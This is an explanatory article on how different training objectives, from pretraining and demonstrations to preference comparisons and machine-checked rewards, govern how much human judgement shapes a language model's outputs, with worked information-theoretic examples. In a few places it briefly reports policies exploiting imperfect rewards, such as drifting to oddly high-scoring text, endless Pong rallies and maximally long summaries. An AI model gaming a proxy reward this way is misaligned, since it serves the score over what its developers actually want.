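# How the training objective determines how much human feedback shapes an AI system's outputs

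## How models are trained and where human judgement enters

A training objective is the quantity that training pushes an AI system to raise or lower. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, developers usually apply several objectives one after another. They train the model to predict text that people wrote, then to reproduce example answers, and then to produce answers that earn a high score. The score can come from a person's preference, a program that checks the answer, or the model itself. Human judgement enters at a different point in each case, and a person's contribution to a given answer ranges from writing all of it to supplying only the question.

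### Language models as policies

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write as

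$$p_\theta(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability of all three together is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.18$.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on scores, describes a model as an agent that takes an action in some state and receives a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called a policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines $\pi(a \mid s)$ as the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. For a language model, Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, while *DéjàQ*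 (2026), a paper on generating training problems, treats each token as an action and the lengthened text as the next state. Both descriptions fit the same model. In most language-model training, however, the reward arrives only once, for the complete response, so the same number applies to every token, including many that had no bearing on the score.

### The usual order of training

The first stage, pretraining, uses very large amounts of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that follows. A token with probability 0.25 gives a loss of 2 bits. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1 bit.

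Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text whether or not the continuation answers anything. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had also gone through the later training stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

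Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the base model to predict the answers. As Lambert explains, they leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model does not also learn to imitate users. Each example still provides a target for every token of the answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose one of four answers earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0. In a common version of the method, the average reward of 0.25 is the baseline, so the update raises the first answer's probability and lowers the others'. If all four earn 0, none differs from the average, and the rewards give the update no direction. The model is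 not shown an example of a better answer, and the rewards can only favour some of the answers it already produces over others.

### The reference model and KL divergence

A reward is usually an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and a policy in reinforcement learning can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. To limit the drift, developers keep a reference model, a frozen earlier copy that is typically the product of supervised fine-tuning, and subtract a penalty when the policy departs from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

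$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $y$. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is

$$0.9 \log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.763 - 0.232 = 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

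With natural logarithms, the same quantity is 0.368 nats. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions gives a different result, 0.737 bits. The divergence also grows without limit as the policy moves its probability onto an answer to which the reference model gives almost none, so the penalty is largest for text that the reference model would almost never write.

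A coefficient, $\beta$, sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence from the starting policy. Suppose that A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and the policy starts at even odds. Staying there yields 0.5 on average, with no penalty. If $\beta$ is 1, moving to 90 per cent on A yields 0.9 minus a penalty of 0.368, or 0.532, which is slightly better. Choosing A every time yields 1 minus 0.693, or 0.307, which is worse than not moving. If $\beta$ is 0.1, choosing A every time yields 0.931, the best of the three options. The coefficient therefore helps determine how much of its earlier training the policy retains as it is optimised for reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT models were trained with a penalty for diverging from a model that had learned from human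 demonstrations. Those demonstrations therefore continued to constrain the policy while a separate reward model scored its outputs.

### One prompt, four training signals

A training signal is the data or score that the training procedure uses to compute the objective. The prompt "explain why the sky is blue" can go with four quite different training signals.

In supervised fine-tuning, a contractor can write an answer for the model to copy. For example, the contractor might explain that the sky is blue because air scatters short wavelengths of sunlight far more than long ones, so blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky. Training then raises the probability of each token in that answer. The contractor has therefore chosen the facts, their order, the tone and the length. Training does not directly raise the probability of an equally good explanation in other words.

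Alternatively, the model writes two answers and a person chooses between them. One answer describes scattering, and the other claims that the sky reflects the ocean. The person picks the first, which contributes at most one bit of information and none of the words. The choice also doesn't show why the person made it, since the first answer may have won because it was correct, shorter or friendlier. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, which makes it practical to collect comparisons in bulk. But people cannot read every answer that reinforcement learning generates, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward.

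A program can't readily tell a good explanation of the sky from a bad one, so an automatic check needs a different question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, says that most open-ended helpfulness can't be checked this way and advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever they can. The developer might ask how many times more strongly air scatters 450-nanometre light than 700-nanometre light. Scattering by air varies with the inverse fourth power of wavelength, so the answer is (700/450)⁴, or about 5.9. A program compares the model's final number with the stored answer and returns 1 or 0, which makes this a verifiable reward. People supplied the question, the stored answer and the permitted margin of error, but they don't read the working, so a response that reaches 5.9 through faulty reasoning receives the same reward as a sound one.

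The last possibility is a self-generated reward. The developer could sample ten responses to the numerical question and reward the number that most of them give. If seven responses give the same wrong number, that number earns the reward. The developer could also instruct the model to mark its own explanation out of ten. People supply the question and perhaps the wording of the marking instruction. The standard comes from the model's parameters, which people shaped earlier through their text and feedback, so their influence on it is only indirect. Developers also use one model to provide judgements for training another. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its DeepSeek-V3 model judge pairs of answers and kept 66,000 pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness.

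### Where people enter

People have five main ways into this process, and most large models use all of them.

| Point of entry | What people supply | A documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Writing produced for other purposes, and the choice of which writing to include | GPT-3, the starting point for InstructGPT, learned from a broad range of internet text |
| Demonstrations | Complete answers to copy | Contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT |
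| Comparisons | A ranking of answers that a model wrote | Contractors' rankings for 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers at a time |
| Written rules and tests | Guidelines, stored answers, software tests | For *DeepSeek-R1*, stored answers to mathematics problems and test cases for code |
| Choice of tasks | The questions on which training takes place | 31,000 customer prompts, without any human labels, for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning |

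People delegate their judgement to a machine when they store a correct answer or write a software test. They decide once what counts as correct, and the machine applies that decision any number of times. They also delegate judgement when they train a reward model, which extends a finite set of human choices to answers that no person has seen.

The points where human judgement enters also overlap. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected them with a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions. The contractors were told to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. These two priorities can lead to different rankings of the same answers, so the written instructions had already shaped the comparisons before any reward model was trained on them.

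The choice of training tasks has a measurable effect on a model's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on some thirteen thousand demonstrations from their contractors. They fine-tuned two other copies on FLAN and T0, large compilations of public language tasks, using roughly a million examples from each. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, evaluators preferred the FLAN model's output to that of the model trained on demonstrations only 30 per cent of the time, and the T0 model's only 27 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the mix of tasks. Public datasets favour classification and short questions, which automatic metrics can score, whereas about 57 per cent of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tasks, because the answers also came from different sources and the test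 prompts resembled the contractors' training prompts. It does show that a small set of suitable examples can be more useful than a much larger set of unsuitable ones.

### A short history

Training on human preferences took its modern form in work on simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward predictor to their choices and trained a policy on its predictions. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues combined demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning in InstructGPT, and their evaluators preferred the output of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original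 GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released later that year, by nearly the same method. Training on checkable answers developed over the same period. *SmolTulu* (2024) traces it to STaR, a 2022 method for improving a model's mathematics with its own reasoning. In November 2024 *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a final stage after supervised and preference training, and two months later *DeepSeek-R1* made machine-checked rewards central to training. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took only about 5 per cent as much computing time as the pretraining of the underlying model. That share has since grown across the field. In 2026 several developers train a set of specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then train a single model to match them. Lambert counts nine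 specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

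## What it means for human feedback to shape an output

The amount of information that people give a model is separate from their counterfactual influence, which is how much the model's outputs would change if they had judged differently. A contractor who writes a long answer on a subject that no user raises supplies plenty of information but barely changes what users read. A developer may shorten every reply by adding three words, "prefer short answers", to the contractors' instructions. It also matters whether a person judged the text directly or delegated the judging to a rule, a test or another model.

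### Counting the information

A less predictable message carries more information. For text, the pretraining loss measures that information in bits. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a research article by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the usual loss at about 1 bit per token. At that rate, a 300-token demonstration carries about 300 bits.

A choice between two answers carries less than its maximum of 1 bit if people choose inconsistently. Suppose that either answer was equally likely to be the better one, and that the choice matches the person's underlying preference with probability $p$. The choice then carries

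$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

| Training signal | Information | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-token demonstration | About 300 bits | 1 bit of surprise per token |
| A comparison without error | 1 bit | Either answer is equally likely to win |
| A comparison with some error | 0.16 bit | The choice matches the preference 73 per cent of the time |
| A ranking of four answers | 4.6 bits | All 24 orders are equally likely, and there are no errors |
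| A machine-checked pass or fail | 1 bit, none of it from a person at that moment | The model passes half the time |
| The same check on a harder task | 0.47 bit, none of it from a person at that moment | The model passes one time in ten |

On these assumptions, about 1,900 comparisons at 73 per cent accuracy carry as much information as one demonstration.

The figure of 300 bits is a rough measure of what a model would need to memorise the demonstration word for word. Thinking Machines notes that learning the general lesson takes less. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an analysis from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates the capacity of GPT-4's parameters at 3 × 10¹³ bits and divides it by about 10¹³ training tokens. That gives 3 bits per token, or 900 bits for the same demonstration. But the calculation assumes each parameter stores about 30 bits, while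 Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the demonstration carries only 60 bits.

The limit of 1 bit for a pass or fail follows from how the simplest reinforcement-learning methods update a model. Each update multiplies a direction, which depends only on the text the model wrote, by a score. The developer's aims affect the update only through the score, so the update can't carry more information about those aims than the score does. Thinking Machines tested whether a model could therefore learn from such scores with few trainable parameters. Llama 3.1 8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which yields at most about 320,000 bits. When the researchers froze the model and trained about 3 million added parameters, it learned as well as when they trained all 8 billion. This result is consistent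 with the 1-bit limit, but it shows only that the added parameters could store what the model learned.

A person contributes even fewer of those bits. If the stored answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, it contains at most 10 bits, whether the program checks 16 attempts against it or 16,000.

### What counts as a person's preference

The 73 per cent in the table resembles a figure from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study in which contractors compared summaries. In evaluations of the study's models, contractors agreed with the researchers 73 per cent of the time, and with one another equally often. Because either person in a pair can err, these rates understate how often each person's choices match a shared preference. If two people share a preference and err independently, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that each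 is right. Agreement of 73 per cent then implies that each is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a comparison carries 0.36 bit, more than twice the figure in the table.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, which the paper treats as a practical ceiling for any model trained on their choices. But if the experts shared a preference and made independent errors, a model that always chose the report they preferred would match any one of them about 83 per cent of the time. They may not have shared a preference, since agreement was clearly higher on law than on the arts, which suggests that some of the disagreement was a matter of taste.

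People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

Even when the reward is known, the count depends on which theory of how people choose is assumed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared people's choices with the predictions of two such theories. The choices matched the theory that people prefer the behaviour with the higher total reward 54.8 per cent of the time, and the theory that they prefer the behaviour that falls least short of the best available 69.9 per cent of the time. By the formula above, each choice carried 0.007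 bit under the first theory and 0.12 bit under the second.

### How 900 comparisons produced a backflip

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of the simulated-robot work by Christiano and colleagues, describes the 900 comparisons behind the backflip as 900 bits of feedback. The true amount could be higher, because people could also declare a tie, or lower, because they make mistakes. The reward predictor allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answered at random, which would reduce the total to about 640 bits. In either case, the human feedback contained little information.

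The robot began with random movements and accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, while the clips that people compared totaled at most an hour. Nobody specified a joint angle or the force of a push. Each comparison narrowed the range of reward functions consistent with people's choices, and the fitted function then scored all of the robot's experience, including the parts nobody watched. The comparisons identified the goal, and the robot learned how to reach it from the simulator. Identifying a goal can take very few bits, since twenty error-free answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from about a million.

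The effect of a given number of comparisons also depends on the model that learns from them. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that a robot learned to do several backflips in each jump from only 300 comparisons when its reward model took the sequence of movements into account. The robot failed to learn the task with a reward model that scored each moment separately and so could not count rotations. The effect also depends on when the comparisons are collected. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for the video game Pong at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and played endless rallies. Human error can't explain this failure, because the comparisons came from a program that knew the true score.

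For language models, pretraining plays much the same role as the simulator did for the robot. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay whose author calls it speculative, argues that most of the bits in pretraining concern words irrelevant to a given task, while every bit of a reward concerns the task. A pretrained model may also need only a few more bits to reach the desired behaviour. If it already behaves as the developer wants in one answer out of 1,000, about 10 bits are enough to single out that behaviour. The essay contrasts this with game-playing systems that start from nothing and learn everything from reward. This argument explains the backflip less well, since that robot also started from nothing, and it assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* offers some support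 for the general claim, as its model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on comparisons, outperformed one with 12 billion that had learned only from written examples.

### What would change if people had judged differently

To define counterfactual influence, let $J$ be the judgements that people gave and $J'$ an alternative set. Let $\pi_J$ and $\pi_{J'}$ be the policies that the same training procedure produces from each, with the same starting model and prompts. For a prompt $x$ and any measurable property $f$ of an answer $y$, such as its length, the influence of the change is

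$$\Delta_f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{J'}(\cdot\mid x)}[f(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_J(\cdot\mid x)}[f(y)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over answers. Because two runs on identical data can differ by chance, a fair test also averages over repeated runs.

Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and seven choose A. The developer fits a reward model to their choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu and colleagues describe as turning a difference in reward into a probability of preference. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1, the best policy writes A 70 per cent of the time. If one of the seven had chosen B, it would write A 60 per cent of the time, so that person's influence is 10 percentage points.

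How much human feedback shapes an output depends on which change to the feedback one considers. If a system always gave the majority's answer and ten people voted seven to three, changing any one vote would leave the output the same, but reversing all ten would change it. A single judgement can therefore make no difference on its own even when the judgements together determine the output.

One can also ask how the outputs would differ if other people had given the feedback. Ouyang and colleagues showed InstructGPT's answers to contractors who had produced none of its training data, and these contractors preferred them to GPT-3's about as often as the original contractors did. This suggests that feedback from similar contractors would have produced a similar model. It is weak evidence about people with other values, and GPT-3's answers were easy to improve on. Sometimes the answer is clear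 without another experiment. In OpenAI's summarisation work, contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models converged on the longest length allowed. If the contractors had preferred short summaries, nearly every summary would probably have been different.

### Estimating influence without retraining

A direct test requires a new training run for every judgement that one wants to examine. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the result from a single run. They give one training example slightly more weight and calculate how the fitted model would respond. If $\theta^*$ is the fitted parameters, $\ell(z_i)$ the loss on example $z_i$, and $f$ the quantity of interest, the influence is

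$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_i) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^*)$$

The last factor gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss, so its inverse reduces the pull in directions where moving the parameters would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data. The first factor converts the resulting movement into a change in $f$.

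For example, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. The influence of the 10 on the average is 10 − 4 = 6, and removing one number out of four changes its weight by −1/4. The approximation therefore gives an average of 4 − 6/4 = 2.5 without the 10. The real average is 2, so the approximation gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the technique to reward models. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and reversed 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour longer answers. They then measured each comparison's influence on the reward model's loss over a separate set of comparisons in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. A randomly chosen reversed label scored as more harmful than a randomly chosen intact one about 80 per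 cent of the time. When the researchers reversed labels to favour flattery instead, the figure was 71 per cent. In the original dataset, with no labels reversed, human reviewers found that 47 of the 100 comparisons scored as most harmful had the wrong label, against 13 in a random 100.

These scores depend heavily on which comparisons are used to measure the loss. When Min and colleagues used comparisons from a different dataset, their detection rate for length bias fell from 80 to 62 per cent. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used influence scores to decide which of about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries to drop. To save computing time, the experiment left out the original posts, so its reward model could not check whether a summary was accurate.

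Both studies measure influence on a reward model, but users read the output of a policy trained against that reward model with reinforcement learning. A label can greatly change the reward model's scores for a type of answer and still have no effect on users if the policy never writes that type of answer.

### Direct and delegated judgement

Human judgement shapes an output directly when a person wrote or judged the specific text used to compute a training update. Developers can also delegate that judgement to a stored answer, a software test or a reward model, but any error in the substitute can then recur across all the text it is used to score.

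*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a recent study, measures how far models' judgements differ from people's. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Among 291 clear preferences, a language model acting as judge predicted the participant's choice 59.6 per cent of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8 per cent. Both favoured the personalised answers much more often than the participants did. A reward model that the researchers fitted to participants' choices reached 72.8 per cent on people whose choices it had not seen, so prediction improved when the model was trained on human judgements of the same kind of case. The researchers selected pairs in which the stored facts made a large difference, so the gap between models and people may be smaller in ordinary use.

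High agreement among automatic judges doesn't establish that they represent people well, because models with similar training can agree as a result of a shared bias. In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with one another on more than 90 per cent of comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80 per cent.

### Hard cases

AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself, without human games. The results of its games carry many bits of information, since the program can't predict them all, but they follow from the rules and no person supplied them. There was no human feedback to vary, but different rules could have changed the program's moves. For example, White receives extra points because Black moves first, and a different number of points would change which positions are won. Human judgement therefore enters through the definition of winning, which does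 not favour one winning style over another.

Checking a claim that a system learned only from the rules also requires examining its environment. Simulated robot tasks often end an attempt when the robot falls over, which hints to the learner that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings so that the hint would not affect their test of human feedback.

Suppose people write a 1,500-token document of principles, and a model uses it to compare 100,000 pairs of another model's answers. At 1 bit per token, the document supplies at most about 1,500 bits, however many verdicts follow. The verdicts also depend on the judging model's own training, which contains human text and often human feedback. To separate the two influences, a developer can reverse one principle, rerun the judge on the same pairs and count the verdicts that change. If 30,000 change, the principle strongly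 influences the judging. If only 300 change, the judge's earlier training probably decides most cases, and the document mostly describes what the judge would do without it.

**A model trained on text written by an earlier model.** Let $H$ be the human judgements behind the earlier model $M_1$, $T$ the text it writes, and $M_2$ what a new model learns from that text alone. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, gives

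$$I(H;M_2) \le I(H;T) \le I(H;M_1)$$

where $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another. Each step can lose information about the original judgements but can't add any. A 300-token answer from the earlier model may still give the new one about 300 bits, but people have supplied none of them afresh. Those people nevertheless retain counterfactual influence, since different judgements would have produced a different $M_1$, different text and a different $M_2$. An influence function applied only to the new model would credit the machine-written text, so the developer must also trace the earlier model's training to find the people behind it. If someone reads four machine-written answers and keeps the best, that choice adds up to 2 bits of new and direct human judgement, although the machine still wrote every word.

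## Learning from human demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining loss to demonstrations. For an answer $y$ of $k$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the losses at the individual tokens add up to the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The human targets include the greeting, the commas and any spelling mistake, and the formula gives important tokens no extra weight. Lambert contrasts this with training on preferences, where the feedback concerns a whole response and also shows the model what to avoid, which a demonstration does not do.

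### Matching the demonstrators' distribution

People answer the same prompt in different ways. Let $\pi_H(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen demonstrator writes $y$. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, set out the standard result that the average loss has two parts. Adding and subtracting $\log \pi_H$ gives

$$-\sum_y \pi_H \log \pi_\theta = \sum_y \pi_H \log \frac{\pi_H}{\pi_\theta} - \sum_y \pi_H \log \pi_H = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H \parallel \pi_\theta) + \mathcal{H}(\pi_H)$$

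The last term is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, which measures how much those answers vary. Training can't change this term, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's.

Suppose that 70 per cent of demonstrators answer A and 30 per cent answer B. If the model gives A a probability of $q$, the average loss is

$$-0.7\log_2 q - 0.3\log_2(1-q)$$

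This comes to 1 bit at $q = 0.5$, 0.881 bits at $q = 0.7$ and 1.103 bits at $q = 0.9$. The minimum is at 0.7, so the fitted model answers A 70 per cent of the time. The result is the same if A is a popular misconception and B is correct, because the formula doesn't include the quality of the answers. A developer who wants more of B has to change the demonstrations. How the developer runs the model also matters, since always taking the most probable answer would give A every time.

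The demonstrators' distribution comes first in this divergence, while the policy comes first in the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning. Because of this order, the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for something people do write approaches zero, so the model spreads its probability over all the demonstrated answers, even rare ones. A model too simple to represent two separate groups of answers may also give probability to answers between them that nobody gave.

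### Chess models that copy people

In chess, researchers can compare copying people with trying to win, because websites record millions of human moves and engines can grade each one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, adapted the neural network of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, and trained it on human games from the website Lichess instead. They produced nine models, called Maia, each trained on 12 million games between players in a narrow band of skill ratings.

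The researchers measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's first choice is the move the person played. They compared Maia with Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches many moves ahead, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Maia matched human moves more often than either engine across the ratings it had trained on and was better at predicting serious mistakes. Twelve million self-play games are enough to make Leela superhuman, so a shortage of data does not explain why Maia plays like the people it learned from.

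Weakening a chess engine does not make it play like a weak human player. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far Stockfish could search, every version still matched the moves of strong players better than those of weak players. When they let Maia search ahead, it became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves.

Later models improved on these results. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, built a single model that takes both players' ratings as input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which uses the full history of the game. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, presented Maia-3, which has fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters.

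| Test | Stockfish | Leela | Maia | Later models trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, nine rating bands | 33–41% | At most 46% | 46–52.9% | – |
| 2024, average over three skill groups | 38–40% | 44–45% | 49–51% | Maia-2: 53.3% |
| 2026, about 884,000 positions from fast games | Not tested | Not tested | 51.6% | Maia-2: 52.0%; Allie: 55.9%; Maia-3: 57.1% |

The test positions differ between rows, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. No model could come close to 100 per cent, because people choose different moves in the same position. If 70 per cent of players choose one move and 30 per cent another, even a perfect model can match only 70 per cent of their moves. The 2026 comparison also includes GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess. It matched 53.7 per cent of moves, more than Maia-2, but it had the history of each game, while Maia-2 had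 only the current position.

### Whether fine-tuning adds ability or selects a style

Writing demonstrations takes a lot of work, so it matters how many a model needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on only 1,000 examples, without any preference data. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Much of their influence on the model's style came from choosing which examples to include. For example, they discarded Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person, shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096.

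On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43 per cent of cases. Zhou and colleagues explained such results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

Support for this hypothesis came largely from judgements of open-ended answers, which depend heavily on style. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. GPT-4 and another model judge consistently preferred these models' answers to those of models trained on carefully selected examples such as LIMA's.

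Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim on problems with definite answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of new problems and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it chose the LIMA copy's 84 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained models on different numbers of mathematics examples. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100, while reasoning errors continued to fall with thousands more.

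When examples improve a model's accuracy, they might have taught it something new or made an existing skill easier to use, and the improvement alone doesn't show which. To find out, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or parameter changes. On the same kind of mathematics problems, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. Half a kilobyte is far too little to teach a model language and arithmetic from scratch, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

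Getting the best possible score took much more information. After pretraining alone, the smaller Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its maximum score. After its developers' later training stages, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that the later stages make strong performance much easier to reach. Part of the effect may simply come from the training problems in those stages, some of which were from the same benchmark. The bit counts also exclude the researchers' search for each program, so they understate the total effort.

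The answer also varies by task. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the part of later training that amounts to simple adjustments. By its measure, these adjustments account for much of the improvement in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but they are not enough for mathematical reasoning. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews research in which fine-tuning mostly changed stylistic words, and attempts to add new knowledge at this stage made models state more falsehoods. One plausible reason is that training a model to repeat facts it hasn't already learned also teaches it to make claims without a basis for them. Demonstrators may therefore have more control over how a model answers than over the knowledge it draws on.

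### Whether imitation keeps a system understandable

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia partly because AI systems often approach problems differently from people, which can make them hard to interpret and learn from. Tang and colleagues make the same complaint about strong chess engines. The hope is that a system trained to imitate people will remain understandable to them, which depends on four premises:

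1. People can follow what other people write and do.
2. The demonstrations come from people.
3. The trained model's outputs closely resemble the demonstrations.
4. The resemblance continues in the situations where people use the model.

These premises are only about the outputs. The conclusion that people can also understand why the model produced an output requires the further premise that similar outputs come from similar reasons.

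People can understand one another's moves only to a limited extent. Tang and colleagues note that beginners' decisions bear little relation to those of masters, so a beginner may find a move copied from a master as puzzling as an engine's. Move-matching accuracy measures how closely a model resembles people, but not whether anyone understands its moves.

A low loss also does not guarantee that a model's outputs closely resemble human writing. Cross-entropy heavily penalises a model for leaving out what people write, but only lightly for adding things they would not. Suppose a model gives 1 per cent of its probability at every step to tokens that no person would use there, and otherwise matches people exactly. Its loss rises by only 0.0145 bits per token, compared with a usual total of about 1 bit. But a 300-token answer has a 95 per cent chance ($1 - 0.99^{300}$) of containing at least one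 such token.

A model trained on human demonstrations can make errors that build up. During training, it predicts each token from text that a demonstrator wrote, but in use it must continue its own text. Lambert describes fine-tuning as training the model to predict the next token when the preceding text is close to examples it has seen. One unusual token can take the model outside that range, where it has no human target to follow and may be more likely to make another mistake. If a model makes a mistake at 1 per cent of steps and always recovers, it averages one mistake in 100 steps. If it never recovers, so that every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average rises to 37.

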